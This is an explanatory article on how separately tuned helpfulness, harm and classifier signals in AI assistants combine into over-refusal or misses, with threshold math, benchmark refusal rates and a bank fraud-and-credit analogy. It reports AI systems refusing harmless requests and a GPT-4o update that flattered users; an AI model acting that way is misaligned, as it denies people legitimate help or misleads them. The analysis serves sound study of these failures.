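# Conflicts between separately trained safety and helpfulness objectives in AI systems, and how to reconcile them

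## The signals that shape an AI assistant and how they come to disagree

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time, which a company has trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies want the assistant to be useful, but also to refuse help with weapons, fraud and other serious harm. Developers tend to train and measure these qualities separately, with different data and often different staff, and an assistant can do well on every measure but still behave badly as a whole. It may refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. It may also answer harmful ones or flatter its users. Some developers respond by combining safety and helpfulness into one score during training, while others put independent filters around the finished model.

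### How training turns preferences into behaviour

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting model is fluent and knowledgeable but does not reliably answer the questions it is asked. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good responses to example prompts. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually represents helpfulness and safety as scores.

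Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set out the standard version. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that accounts for those choices. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

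$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\right)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the two responses and $r$ is the score. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. A 2 from a helpfulness model and a 2 from a harm model also don't stand for equal amounts of good and harm, which makes the two scores awkward to combine.

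In the reinforcement learning itself, the language model (researchers now call it the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Developers add the penalty because a reward model only approximates people's preferences, and maximising its score without the penalty tends to produce worse responses.

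Developers can use the same method to reduce harm. People mark which of two responses is more harmful, and the developers use these judgments to train a cost model that gives more harmful responses higher scores. They then train the policy to keep those scores low.

Researchers have collected the two kinds of preference separately since at least 2022, when Anthropic's Bai, Jones and colleagues published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They paid workers to hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, but a later batch had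 52,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

Reward models that the team trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other. Training on a mixture of both datasets helped considerably, and larger reward models handled the mixture better. However, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) later measured interference between the two goals inside jointly trained reward models. The conflict also returned during reinforcement learning, when early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

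Bai and colleagues thought this happened because training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Declining to answer is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score on hostile prompts, while real help takes skill. Their own instructions added to the problem by having workers pick the worse response, so the data contained a lot about what to avoid and almost nothing about what a good answer to a dangerous request looks like. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and it advised others to have workers choose the better response instead. At least some of the tension that Anthropic reported therefore came from how it gathered its data. Its follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept the distinction between helpfulness and harmlessness and compared models trained only for helpfulness with models trained for both.

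### Who builds each signal and what counts as success

The teams that train an assistant usually own its reward and cost models. These models are trained on comparisons made by paid workers or, increasingly, by AI judges. A reward model succeeds if it predicts choices outside its training data and if people then prefer the policy it helped to train. It also matters who makes the comparisons. Bai and colleagues let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

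A harmlessness classifier is a separate model that runs beside the finished assistant. It checks the request, the response or both, and decides whether to block or redirect. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team of policy, enforcement, data science and engineering staff that builds such classifiers by prompting or fine-tuning versions of Claude, each to detect a particular kind of violation. Classifiers are typically built from a written usage policy and examples of what it allows and prohibits. A classifier can trigger extra instructions to the assistant or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response. It is judged on whether it catches violations across trillions of fragments of text, without using much computing power or acting too often against harmless use, and not on how good the assistant's answer would have been.

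Product and data teams typically collect product metrics from the people who use the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares it with the existing one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A new version succeeds if users like it better. The same ratings can also serve as a reward in training, as they did in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users. In explaining its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI says it is committed to optimising responses for user benefit and not revenue, but a thumbs-up is only a rough sign of benefit.

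One reason is that people dislike refusals more than wrong answers, at least in the moment. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how often an assistant refused and whether it gave reasons. Participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction was still slightly lower than when the assistant never refused. A team that optimizes only for satisfaction would therefore have a reason to replace honest refusals with confident but invented answers.

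### One question about a drug interaction

Suppose somebody asks how dangerous it is to take an opioid painkiller with a sedative, and how much of each would be too much. This is a dual-use request, meaning its answer could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. The person asking might be a nurse, a worried relative or a patient who already has both drugs at home, but somebody who intends to hurt someone could ask in the same words.

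*Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon, Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) argues that refusing all questions about illicit drugs drives people to less reliable sources. It notes that American physicians may counsel patients about the risks of drugs they could never lawfully prescribe, and that courts have required physicians to warn of dangerous interactions even with illicit substances. It proposes that an assistant answer questions about safety but decline to help people obtain or make drugs. This distinction works well for questions about fentanyl test strips or methamphetamine recipes, but it is harder to apply to questions about amounts, which a careful patient and a poisoner both have reason to ask.

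The table gives invented scores for three possible replies.

| Reply | Helpfulness reward | Cost (harmfulness) | Users who press thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −1 | −2 | 10% |
| Warning, danger signs and where to get help, but no amounts | 1 | −0.5 | 55% |
| Full answer with amounts | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |

The helpfulness model ranks the full answer first. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that 73% of its annotators would choose the full answer over the warning. The cost model ranks the refusal first and predicts that 97% of annotators would judge the full answer more harmful than the refusal. Users agree with the helpfulness model's ranking. A classifier that reads only the request estimates the probability of harmful intent at 0.7 and blocks the request because its threshold is 0.6. If its estimates are accurate, blocking requests with this score is correct seven times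 in ten, and wrongly blocking one harmless question barely changes its overall error rate.

None of these components has malfunctioned. Yet with the classifier on, the system gives the reply that users and the helpfulness model rate worst. A system that follows only the helpfulness model and thumbs ratings gives the reply that the cost model rates worst. No signal ranks the warning first, though it is probably closest to what a pharmacist would say.

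Something like this happens with real people and reward models. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 participants to judge replies to ambiguous requests, each time with an assigned motive, benign or malicious. Participants preferred full answers whatever the motive, which is a good reason not to decide safety questions by user satisfaction. Among replies that held something back, they preferred general information without actionable detail, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, often scored this kind of reply lowest among the ways of holding back. The participants were all in the United States and were playing a role, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary use, but the disagreement in ranking is still hard to dismiss.

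A refusal can also have consequences that aren't reflected in any harm score. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, an 18-year-old asked a chatbot in November 2023 how much kratom, a plant-based painkiller, he could take without overdosing. It reportedly declined to answer and referred him to a health professional. Eleven seconds later he replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and ended the conversation. His mother says he later died of an overdose after months of seeking drug advice from ChatGPT. We can't tell from one case what a better first reply would have changed, but that first exchange would have counted as a success under a measure based on harmful text.

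Averages can hide such conflicts. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched versions of the same task with benign, dual-use and malicious intent. It found that some models looked safe overall but behaved inconsistently across versions or responded differently after a minor paraphrase.

### Unified, layered and joint designs

Developers can combine the signals in broadly three ways. In a unified design, one objective or one model weighs safety and helpfulness together. OpenAI's "safe-completions" are an example. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) scores each response for helpfulness and safety, both from 0 to 1, and trains on the product, so a seriously unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is. Subtracting cost from helpfulness would also be a unified objective. With the invented scores above, the refusal gets 1, the warning 1.5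 and the full answer 0.5, so the warning now wins. Someone still has to choose how heavily to weight cost, and a heavy enough weight would make the refusal win again.

A layered design has separate parts that act in turn, and any of them can stop or redirect a response. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which is known as fallback. At launch this covered most requests about biology and chemistry, and the company acknowledged that it would catch some harmless ones. In such a design, once a classifier flags the drug question, it makes no difference how well the stronger model would have answered it.

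A joint decision rule falls between the two, using the scores from separate models to make one decision. For the drug question, a rule might block any request with a probability of harmful intent above 0.9 and, between 0.5 and 0.9, send the assistant's draft only if its cost is below zero. With the classifier's estimate at 0.7, the rule would send the warning but not the full answer to the same request. Chittepu and colleagues list several earlier projects that did something related during training by combining the outputs of two reward models with a heuristic.

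Real systems mix these designs. OpenAI trains on many weighted reward signals at once, then runs separate safety evaluations that can block a launch. It tests the model on users only after those evaluations. Anthropic's Safeguards staff run classifiers on the deployed model, but they also work with the fine-tuning teams and can prompt changes to the reward models.

It is much less clear how the laboratories divide this work internally, and the public evidence is mostly their own short descriptions. Anthropic distinguishes a research team that studies misuse and monitoring from a wider Safeguards organisation that builds deployment infrastructure and maintains user policies. This reveals little about who sets a given threshold, or whether the people who tune a classifier ever see the reward model's scores. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the Fable 5 launch, listed the model's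 training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders have to infer causes from behaviour, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did in *RefusalBench* when they attributed one provider's refusals of biology prompts to the access path around its models rather than to the models themselves.

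## How separately chosen thresholds combine into worse decisions

In the drug-interaction example, the classifier blocked any request whose estimated probability of harmful intent was above 0.6. Whether 0.6 is a sensible threshold depends on how bad it is to block a harmless request (a false alarm) and how bad it is to let a harmful one through (a miss).

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

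Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_F$. Answering has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Blocking is cheaper when $pC_M > (1-p)C_F$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the classic source for this rule. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 17%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, it falls to 1%. A threshold of 60% makes sense only if turning away a worried patient is 1.5 times as bad as helping a poisoner, which few people would accept.

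It can be right to block a request that is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. With his illustrative figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. When an AI assistant wrongly allows a request, the harm varies at least as much, from a rude limerick to help with a nerve agent, so one threshold can't suit every kind of harm.

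The rule also needs $p$ to be the true probability for the requests that the classifier actually sees. That probability depends on the base rate, meaning the share of requests that are harmful. If the base rate moves from $b$ to $b'$ and nothing else changes, Elkan's correction can be written as

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the best classifier depends only on one ratio: the harmful share of traffic times the severity of a miss, divided by the harmless share times the severity of a false alarm. Cutting the odds of harm to a third therefore has the same effect as making each miss a third as severe. A threshold is right only for the traffic and severities the developer set it for, and adding another layer changes the traffic.

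### Ten thousand requests through two layers

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful. The assistant's model refuses 70% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. A separate classifier, tested alone on the same traffic, flags 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so among both harmful and harmless requests, the classifier flags the same share of those the model refuses as of those it answers.

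The model refuses 70 harmful and 297 harmless requests, and passes 30 harmful and 9,603 harmless ones to the classifier. The classifier then blocks 27 of the 30 harmful requests and 192 of the 9,603 harmless ones. In total, 3 harmful requests get through, and the system stops about 489 harmless ones, or 4.94% of all harmless requests.

When the classifier's team tested it on all traffic, 90 of its 288 alarms were correct, or 31%. On the requests the model lets through, only 27 of 219 alarms are correct, or 12%. The same classifier does worse because the model has already removed most of the harmful requests and very few of the harmless ones.

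Suppose each false alarm counts as one point of harm and each miss counts as five. With no safeguards, all 100 harmful requests are missed, for a total of 500. The model alone lowers the total to 447, and the classifier alone lowers it to 248, so each team could show that its own layer was worth having. With both layers running, however, the total is 504, slightly worse than with no safeguards.

Sorting the requests by which layers object makes the problem easier to see.

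| Who objects | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm | Blocking pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and classifier | 63 | 6 | 91% | 0.1 false alarms |
| Classifier only | 27 | 192 | 12% | 7 false alarms |
| Model only | 7 | 291 | 2.3% | 42 false alarms |
| Neither | 3 | 9,411 | 0.03% | about 3,100 false alarms |

When a miss is as bad as five false alarms, the best rule blocks only if both layers object, which reduces the total harm to the equivalent of 191 false alarms. When a miss is as bad as 7 to 42 false alarms, the best rule follows the classifier and ignores the model's objections. Above 42, the best rule blocks whenever either layer objects, as a layered system does. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands, a miss is surely worse than 42 wrongly refused questions, so stacking the layers is right. The same claim is much harder to believe for mild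 insults or most questions about medicines.

A developer can't require both layers to agree before blocking a request just by putting a classifier behind the model, because a model that has refused has written no answer to send. The developer would have to train the model to refuse less, or have it output a score for its doubts. A smaller change is to keep both layers and raise the classifier's threshold. By Elkan's correction, a request that the classifier scores at 17% has only a 5.8% chance of being harmful if the model hasn't refused it. To keep blocking at a true probability of 17%, the developer has to raise the threshold on the classifier's original score to 39%.

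### When both layers make the same mistakes

Real layers probably don't err independently. They often learn from similar examples, and Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude, the same family as the models they guard. If one layer wrongly flags a harmless question, the other may well flag it too.

Suppose half of the classifier's 198 false alarms fall on requests that the model refuses anyway, and the model also misses 8 of the 10 harmful requests that the classifier misses. The classifier then adds only 99 false alarms, but it catches 22 instead of 27 of the 30 harmful requests that reach it. If the overlap is complete, it adds no false alarms and catches 20.

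| Errors | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests stopped | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 489 | 504 | 789 |
| Partly overlapping | 8 | 396 | 436 | 1,196 |
| Completely overlapping | 10 | 297 | 347 | 1,297 |

When the layers' errors overlap, the system stops fewer harmless requests but lets through more harmful ones, so whether overlap helps or hurts depends on how much harm a miss does. With these error rates, the system will stop between 297 and 495 harmless requests and let through between 0 and 10 harmful ones, depending on the overlap. If the errors are independent, the number of false alarms is almost at the top of its range. A developer who multiplies the layers' error rates assumes independence, and will therefore overestimate over-refusal and underestimate the danger from misses if the errors overlap.

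With partial overlap, agreement between the layers is also weaker evidence of harm. Both object to 68 harmful and 99 harmless requests, so a request that both object to has a 41% chance of being harmful instead of 91%. If one miss is as bad as five false alarms, following the classifier alone is now slightly better than requiring both to object, with errors equivalent to 248 false alarms instead of 259. Elkan's correction also stops working, because it assumes that only the share of harmful requests has changed. The harmful requests that get past the model are now also harder to recognise, so the developer has to recalibrate the classifier on the requests that the model lets through.

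### Setting the rules as a team

Economists have studied this kind of problem in the theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak introduced in 1955 and developed with Roy Radner in a 1972 book. The members of a team work towards the same payoff but know different things. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, describes the task as choosing everyone's decision rules jointly and in advance to maximize the expected shared payoff.

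In Arrow's example, several managers each know only how much of one resource is available. A joint product needs equal amounts of all the resources, and anything left over has a less valuable use elsewhere. Under the best rule, every manager contributes their stock up to a common ceiling. They can follow this rule without talking to each other, but somebody has to calculate the ceiling from what is known about all the stocks. Safety layers can likewise run separately as long as somebody chooses their thresholds together.

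In *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis applies the theory to sensors that each send a short message to a centre, which makes the final decision. If the sensors' errors are independent in the sense used above, each sensor's best rule is a threshold, but the right value depends on all the other sensors' thresholds. Tuning one sensor at a time can stop at a point where changing any single threshold doesn't help, even though changing several at once would.

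The two teams can get stuck in this way on the 10,000 requests. Suppose a miss counts as much as five false alarms and only the model's refusals are switched on, giving a weighted error total of 447. The model's team would raise the total to 500 by switching the refusals off, and the classifier's team would raise it to 504 by switching the classifier on. Neither team has a reason to act alone, but making both changes would lower the total to 248.

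Even identical sensors sometimes need different thresholds. Tsitsiklis gives a case in which two simultaneous errors are disastrous, so the sensors do better if they rarely make the same mistake. However, numerical experiments suggest that equal thresholds often perform nearly as well. The messages that work best for the whole system can also be very poor decisions when judged individually, which is a bigger problem for teams that test each layer alone.

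Yüksel and Saldi note that tuning members one at a time may be enough when the expected cost is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. The expected cost of choosing between blocking and answering is not guaranteed to be convex. The general problem is intractable when errors are dependent, but a developer with two layers that each produce one score can try every pair of thresholds on logged requests, which is only 10,000 pairs if each layer has a hundred settings.

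### Similar requests can get different treatment

A measure of total harm doesn't show who is harmed. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that classifiers can each meet a standard called individual fairness and still break it together. The standard requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of each outcome. One of their examples is college admissions, where a student succeeds if at least one college admits them. A layered assistant combines decisions in a similar way, since a request fails if any layer rejects it.

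Two independent safety layers might each block one harmless question 2% of the time and a similar one 4% of the time. Together, they would block the questions 3.96% and 7.84% of the time, nearly doubling the gap of 2 percentage points. If the developer tolerated a gap of at most 2 points, each layer would meet that limit on its own, but the combined system would exceed it.

Dwork and Ilvento also give a condition under which adding a fair classifier is safe. If the existing system and the new classifier each return a positive result for every person at least half the time, combining them doesn't widen the gaps. For safety layers, a positive result is a block, and they block harmless requests far less than half the time, which is the range where the gaps grow.

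One part of a system can also undo another's fairness by acting first. In Dwork and Ilvento's advertising example, an employer bids the same amount to show a job ad to equally qualified men and women, but reaches fewer women because sellers of household goods outbid it for their attention. Similarly, a model that would answer nurses and patients alike won't do so in practice if a classifier in front of it blocks more of the patients' questions. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts separately can't show whether the whole system is fair, since they also build fair systems from parts that look unfair.

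### When separate tuning is harmless

Separate tuning does little damage when the layers rarely act on the same requests. A fraud classifier blocks few of the requests that a model's self-harm training affects, so each team can weigh misses against false alarms on its own. Separate tuning also matters less when a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that almost any extra catch is worthwhile. In the independent example, this happens when one miss is as bad as more than 42 false alarms. A team can also tune its layer alone if the other layers stay fixed and it uses the traffic they let through, although the resulting pair may not be the best available.

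The danger is greatest when two layers target the same harm, each team tunes on all traffic, and false alarms do enough harm to matter. Even well-matched thresholds go out of date when the model changes. If a new model refused 40% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, instead of 70% and 3%, the right threshold on the classifier's original score would fall from 39% to 25%. This assumes that the model's and classifier's errors are independent and that missed harms and false alarms are weighted as before.

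### Measuring the whole system

A developer can find these problems by sending the same requests through the complete system and counting misses and over-refusals together. Overlap between layers is visible only if the developer records what every layer would have decided, even after another layer has stopped the request.

Public tests cover part of this. Early over-refusal tests used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 harmless prompts, and the hard subset of OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) alone has 1,319. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran these and several other sets on six models in August 2026, counting a reply as a refusal only if two AI judges from other companies agreed that it was one. FalseReject (2025) is another set of harmless prompts, while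 HarmBench consists of harmful ones.

| Share of prompts refused | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model's own refusals | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
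| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

XSTest no longer separates these models, but the newer test sets do. Opus 5 has the lowest refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard counting only the model's own refusals, but the third highest once Anthropic's classifier blocks are included. The other companies' blocks were too few to change that ranking. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That fits Jordan's count of the model's own refusals, but a user with a harmless question goes without an answer whether the model refuses it or the classifier blocks it.

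The same classifier accounts for much of the protection on HarmBench, so neither column is very informative without the other. Jordan's counts can't show how much the layers overlap, because the classifier stops a request before the model finishes answering, so nobody knows which blocked prompts the model would have refused anyway.

Refusals are also hard to count. A provider's service may return an empty reply or a safety flag with no text, which *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) treats as a separate kind of refusal. Searching replies for stock refusal phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. Across Jordan's full set of prompts, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% when the judges found 20.9%, and Opus 5's at 7.0% when they found 11.5%. Evaluators must also decide how to score answers from a weaker model that steps in when the main one refuses. According to DeepLearning.AI's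 *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included the weaker model's answers in its score for Claude Fable 5, while Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a subject in which the assistant refuses most harmless requests. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts 91.7% of the time, though they tested only 12 such prompts, five times each. Wording also affects refusals. One alternative framing of their full prompt set raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

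Rates on deliberately difficult prompts also don't predict rates in ordinary use, so a developer needs a sample of its own traffic. Ten thousand requests would give a good estimate of over-refusal but a poor estimate of how often harmful requests get through. If 100 of those requests are harmful and 3 get through, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%. That range is too wide to tell independent errors from the partial overlap described above, so the developer has to collect many more harmful requests and then weight the results to match their real share of traffic.

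## What banks learned from deciding fraud and credit separately

Banks have long faced a similar conflict in lending. They can lose money to fraud, when the borrower never meant to repay, or to default, when a genuine borrower fails to repay. Banks usually estimate these risks with separate models, each with its own cutoff. The comparison with AI assistants is useful because a bank can measure both kinds of mistake in money and calculate what separate cutoffs cost it.

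### How a loan application moves through a bank

A loan applicant in the United States gives the bank a name, date of birth, address and Social Security or other taxpayer number. The bank first checks that the identity is real and belongs to the applicant. It may ask the Social Security Administration whether the name and date of birth match the number, and it uses a fraud model to look for warning signs such as many applications from one device or address.

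If the application passes, the bank orders a credit report, and a credit model estimates the probability of default from information such as past repayments, existing debts and income. The bank then sets the interest rate and fees and decides how much it will lend. Finally, it approves the loan, declines it or refers the application to an employee. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises what 13 banks told its supervisors about this work. AI models mostly supported human decisions on credit, although the banks sometimes automated decisions on small retail loans.

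Lenders differ in whether they check for fraud or credit first, but checking for fraud first avoids paying for credit reports on applicants who don't exist. A drawback is that the bank then makes the fraud check before working out how much the loan would earn.

### Why fraud and credit became separate jobs

A fraud team studies devices, internet addresses and links between accounts, and may have only seconds to stop a payment. A credit team studies years of borrowing and repayment, and can usually take longer. Their tools also differ somewhat. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 13 banks mainly used models based on decision trees for both jobs, but used neural networks mostly for fraud.

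The teams also learn about their mistakes at different speeds. When a criminal borrows in a real person's name, the victim tends to notice and complain, so the fraud team soon gets a label, a record of whether the application was fraudulent. The credit team may wait months or years to see whether a borrower repays. The bank also records fraud and credit losses in separate accounts, so each team has its own losses to reduce.

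Regulation can give banks another reason to keep fraud and credit models separate. The European Union's AI Act classifies most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but most banks in the workshops didn't expect it to treat fraud detection that way. A bank that merged the two into one model would probably bring its fraud detection under the stricter rules.

### Two acceptable risks can add up to a bad loan

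Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $300, a default costs it $3,000 and a fraud costs it $5,000. Under the threshold rule in the previous section, the fraud team breaks even at a 5.7% chance of fraud (300/5,300) and the credit team at a 9.1% chance of default (300/3,300). An applicant with a 3% chance of being a fraudster and, if genuine, a 5% chance of defaulting passes both tests comfortably.

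The bank should still expect to lose money. A genuine applicant with this default risk is worth 95% of $300 minus 5% of $3,000, which is $135. Including the risk of fraud, the expected result in dollars is

$$0.97 \times 135 - 0.03 \times 5000 \approx -19$$

Each team has set its cutoff as though the whole $300 could go toward its own risk. But the risk of default uses up $165, leaving $135, enough to cover a fraud risk of only 2.6%.

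The bank can also make the opposite mistake and decline a profitable loan. Suppose another loan would earn $900, and the applicant has a 6% fraud risk and a 1% default risk. The fraud team declines the application because 6% is above its fixed cutoff of 5.7%. But a genuine applicant of this kind is worth $861, so the bank loses an expected profit of about $509. The fraud team chose its cutoff for loans that earn $300 and never adjusted it for more valuable ones.

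A joint decision rule gets both cases right. Let $m$ be the profit on a repaid loan, $d$ the default risk of a genuine applicant, $L_D$ the loss from a default, $f$ the fraud risk and $L_F$ the loss from a fraud. The value of a genuine applicant is

$$V = (1-d)\,m - d\,L_D$$

If $V$ is positive, the bank should approve the loan when

$$f < \frac{V}{V + L_F}$$

The table applies the rule to four applicants, with the same losses from default and fraud as before.

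| Profit if repaid | Fraud risk | Default risk if genuine | Separate cutoffs | Expected result | Highest fraud risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1% | 2% | Approve | +$182 | 4.5% |
| $300 | 3% | 5% | Approve | −$19 | 2.6% |
| $300 | 5.6% | 9% | Approve | −$277 | 0.06% |
| $900 | 6% | 1% | Decline | +$509 | 14.7% |

A loss of $19 is small, but the third applicant also passes both tests and loses the bank almost as much as a good loan earns. If applicants for the $300 loan were spread evenly over every combination of risks that both teams accept, about half would be unprofitable. Real applicants probably cluster at the low end of those risks, so the true share should be smaller.

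The bank could avoid such losses by lowering both fixed cutoffs, for example to 2.6% for fraud and 5% for default. But it would then refuse someone with a 4% fraud risk and a 1% default risk, who is worth $56 to the bank. No fixed pair of cutoffs can do as well as the joint rule, because the acceptable level of one risk depends on the other.

The bank has options besides approving or declining. Suppose checking the first unprofitable applicant's documents costs $10 and catches two-thirds of fraudsters without turning away anyone genuine. The expected result would rise from a loss of $19 to a profit of $71.

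The bank can do all this with separate models and teams. It needs two accurate probabilities, an estimate of what the loan will earn and one rule that uses them all. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) went further on the credit side in *Task-Based Learning via Task-Oriented Prediction Network with Applications in Finance*. They point out that banks often train a model to predict default, choose a cutoff afterwards and judge the result by total profit. Their system learned an approximation of the final measure and trained the prediction model on that. It outperformed models with standard training objectives on a credit-risk task, but the data were confidential and the task did not combine credit with fraud.

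### When the bank records fraud as bad credit

The joint rule fails if the probabilities are wrong, and separate loss accounts can make them wrong. The best-documented case is synthetic identity fraud, in which a criminal combines real and invented details to create a person who doesn't exist. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes how the criminal applies for credit in the invented name, which causes a credit bureau to open a file even if the lender says no. The criminal keeps applying until a lender accepts, then makes small purchases and pays them off to build a good credit history.

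Eventually the criminal borrows as much as possible and disappears, which the industry calls busting out. In one of the Federal Reserve's examples, a fraudster who owes $20,000 on a credit line pays it off with a bad cheque, spends another $20,000 before the cheque bounces, and disappears with $40,000 in cash or goods.

This kind of fraud is hard for both teams to detect. No victim complains about strange charges, and the account looks normal for months or years. The firm ID Analytics found that fraud models built for ordinary identity theft missed 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants. The applicant may also score well on the credit model, because the criminal has deliberately built a good credit history. A bank that relaxes its fraud checks for people with high credit scores would therefore make this fraud easier.

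When a criminal using a synthetic identity stops paying, they look like a customer who has run out of money, and the bank often books a credit loss. The Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud* warns that this trains the fraud model to treat suspicious behaviour as good. The training data label the account as honest, so the model learns from the criminal's behaviour as if it were an honest customer's.

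The credit team's data are also distorted, because they now contain defaults by people who never existed. The team may respond with stricter lending rules. The Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud* notes that a lender with such rules could lose customers and revenue without preventing the fraud.

The earlier applicant has a 3% fraud risk and a 5% default risk. If the bank has recorded two-thirds of similar frauds as defaults, its fraud model now estimates the fraud risk at 1%, and its credit model estimates the default risk at 6.9%. If the bank still values a default at $3,000, the joint rule predicts a profit of $21 and approves the loan. The true expected result is still a loss of $19. The $40 difference arises because the bank loses $5,000 to fraud on 2% of such applicants but counts each of those losses as a $3,000 default.

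The wrong label also helps criminals try again. A loss labeled as credit leaves no fraud warning on the identity, so the criminal can dispute the missed payments, get them removed from the credit report and reapply with a clean record. The Federal Reserve calls this credit washing.

The Federal Reserve suggests using debt collection to find out whether a real person owes the money, then telling both the credit and fraud teams the result. Collectors often can't tell, so investigators may have to look further. The advice is sensible, but the Fed's two toolkit papers don't measure how much correct labels improve a fraud model. The size of the problem is also uncertain. One consultancy put the average loss at $15,000 per synthetic identity in 2016, while FiVerity, a company that sells fraud detection, later put the average bust-out at $90,000.

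### How the Basel rules divide the losses

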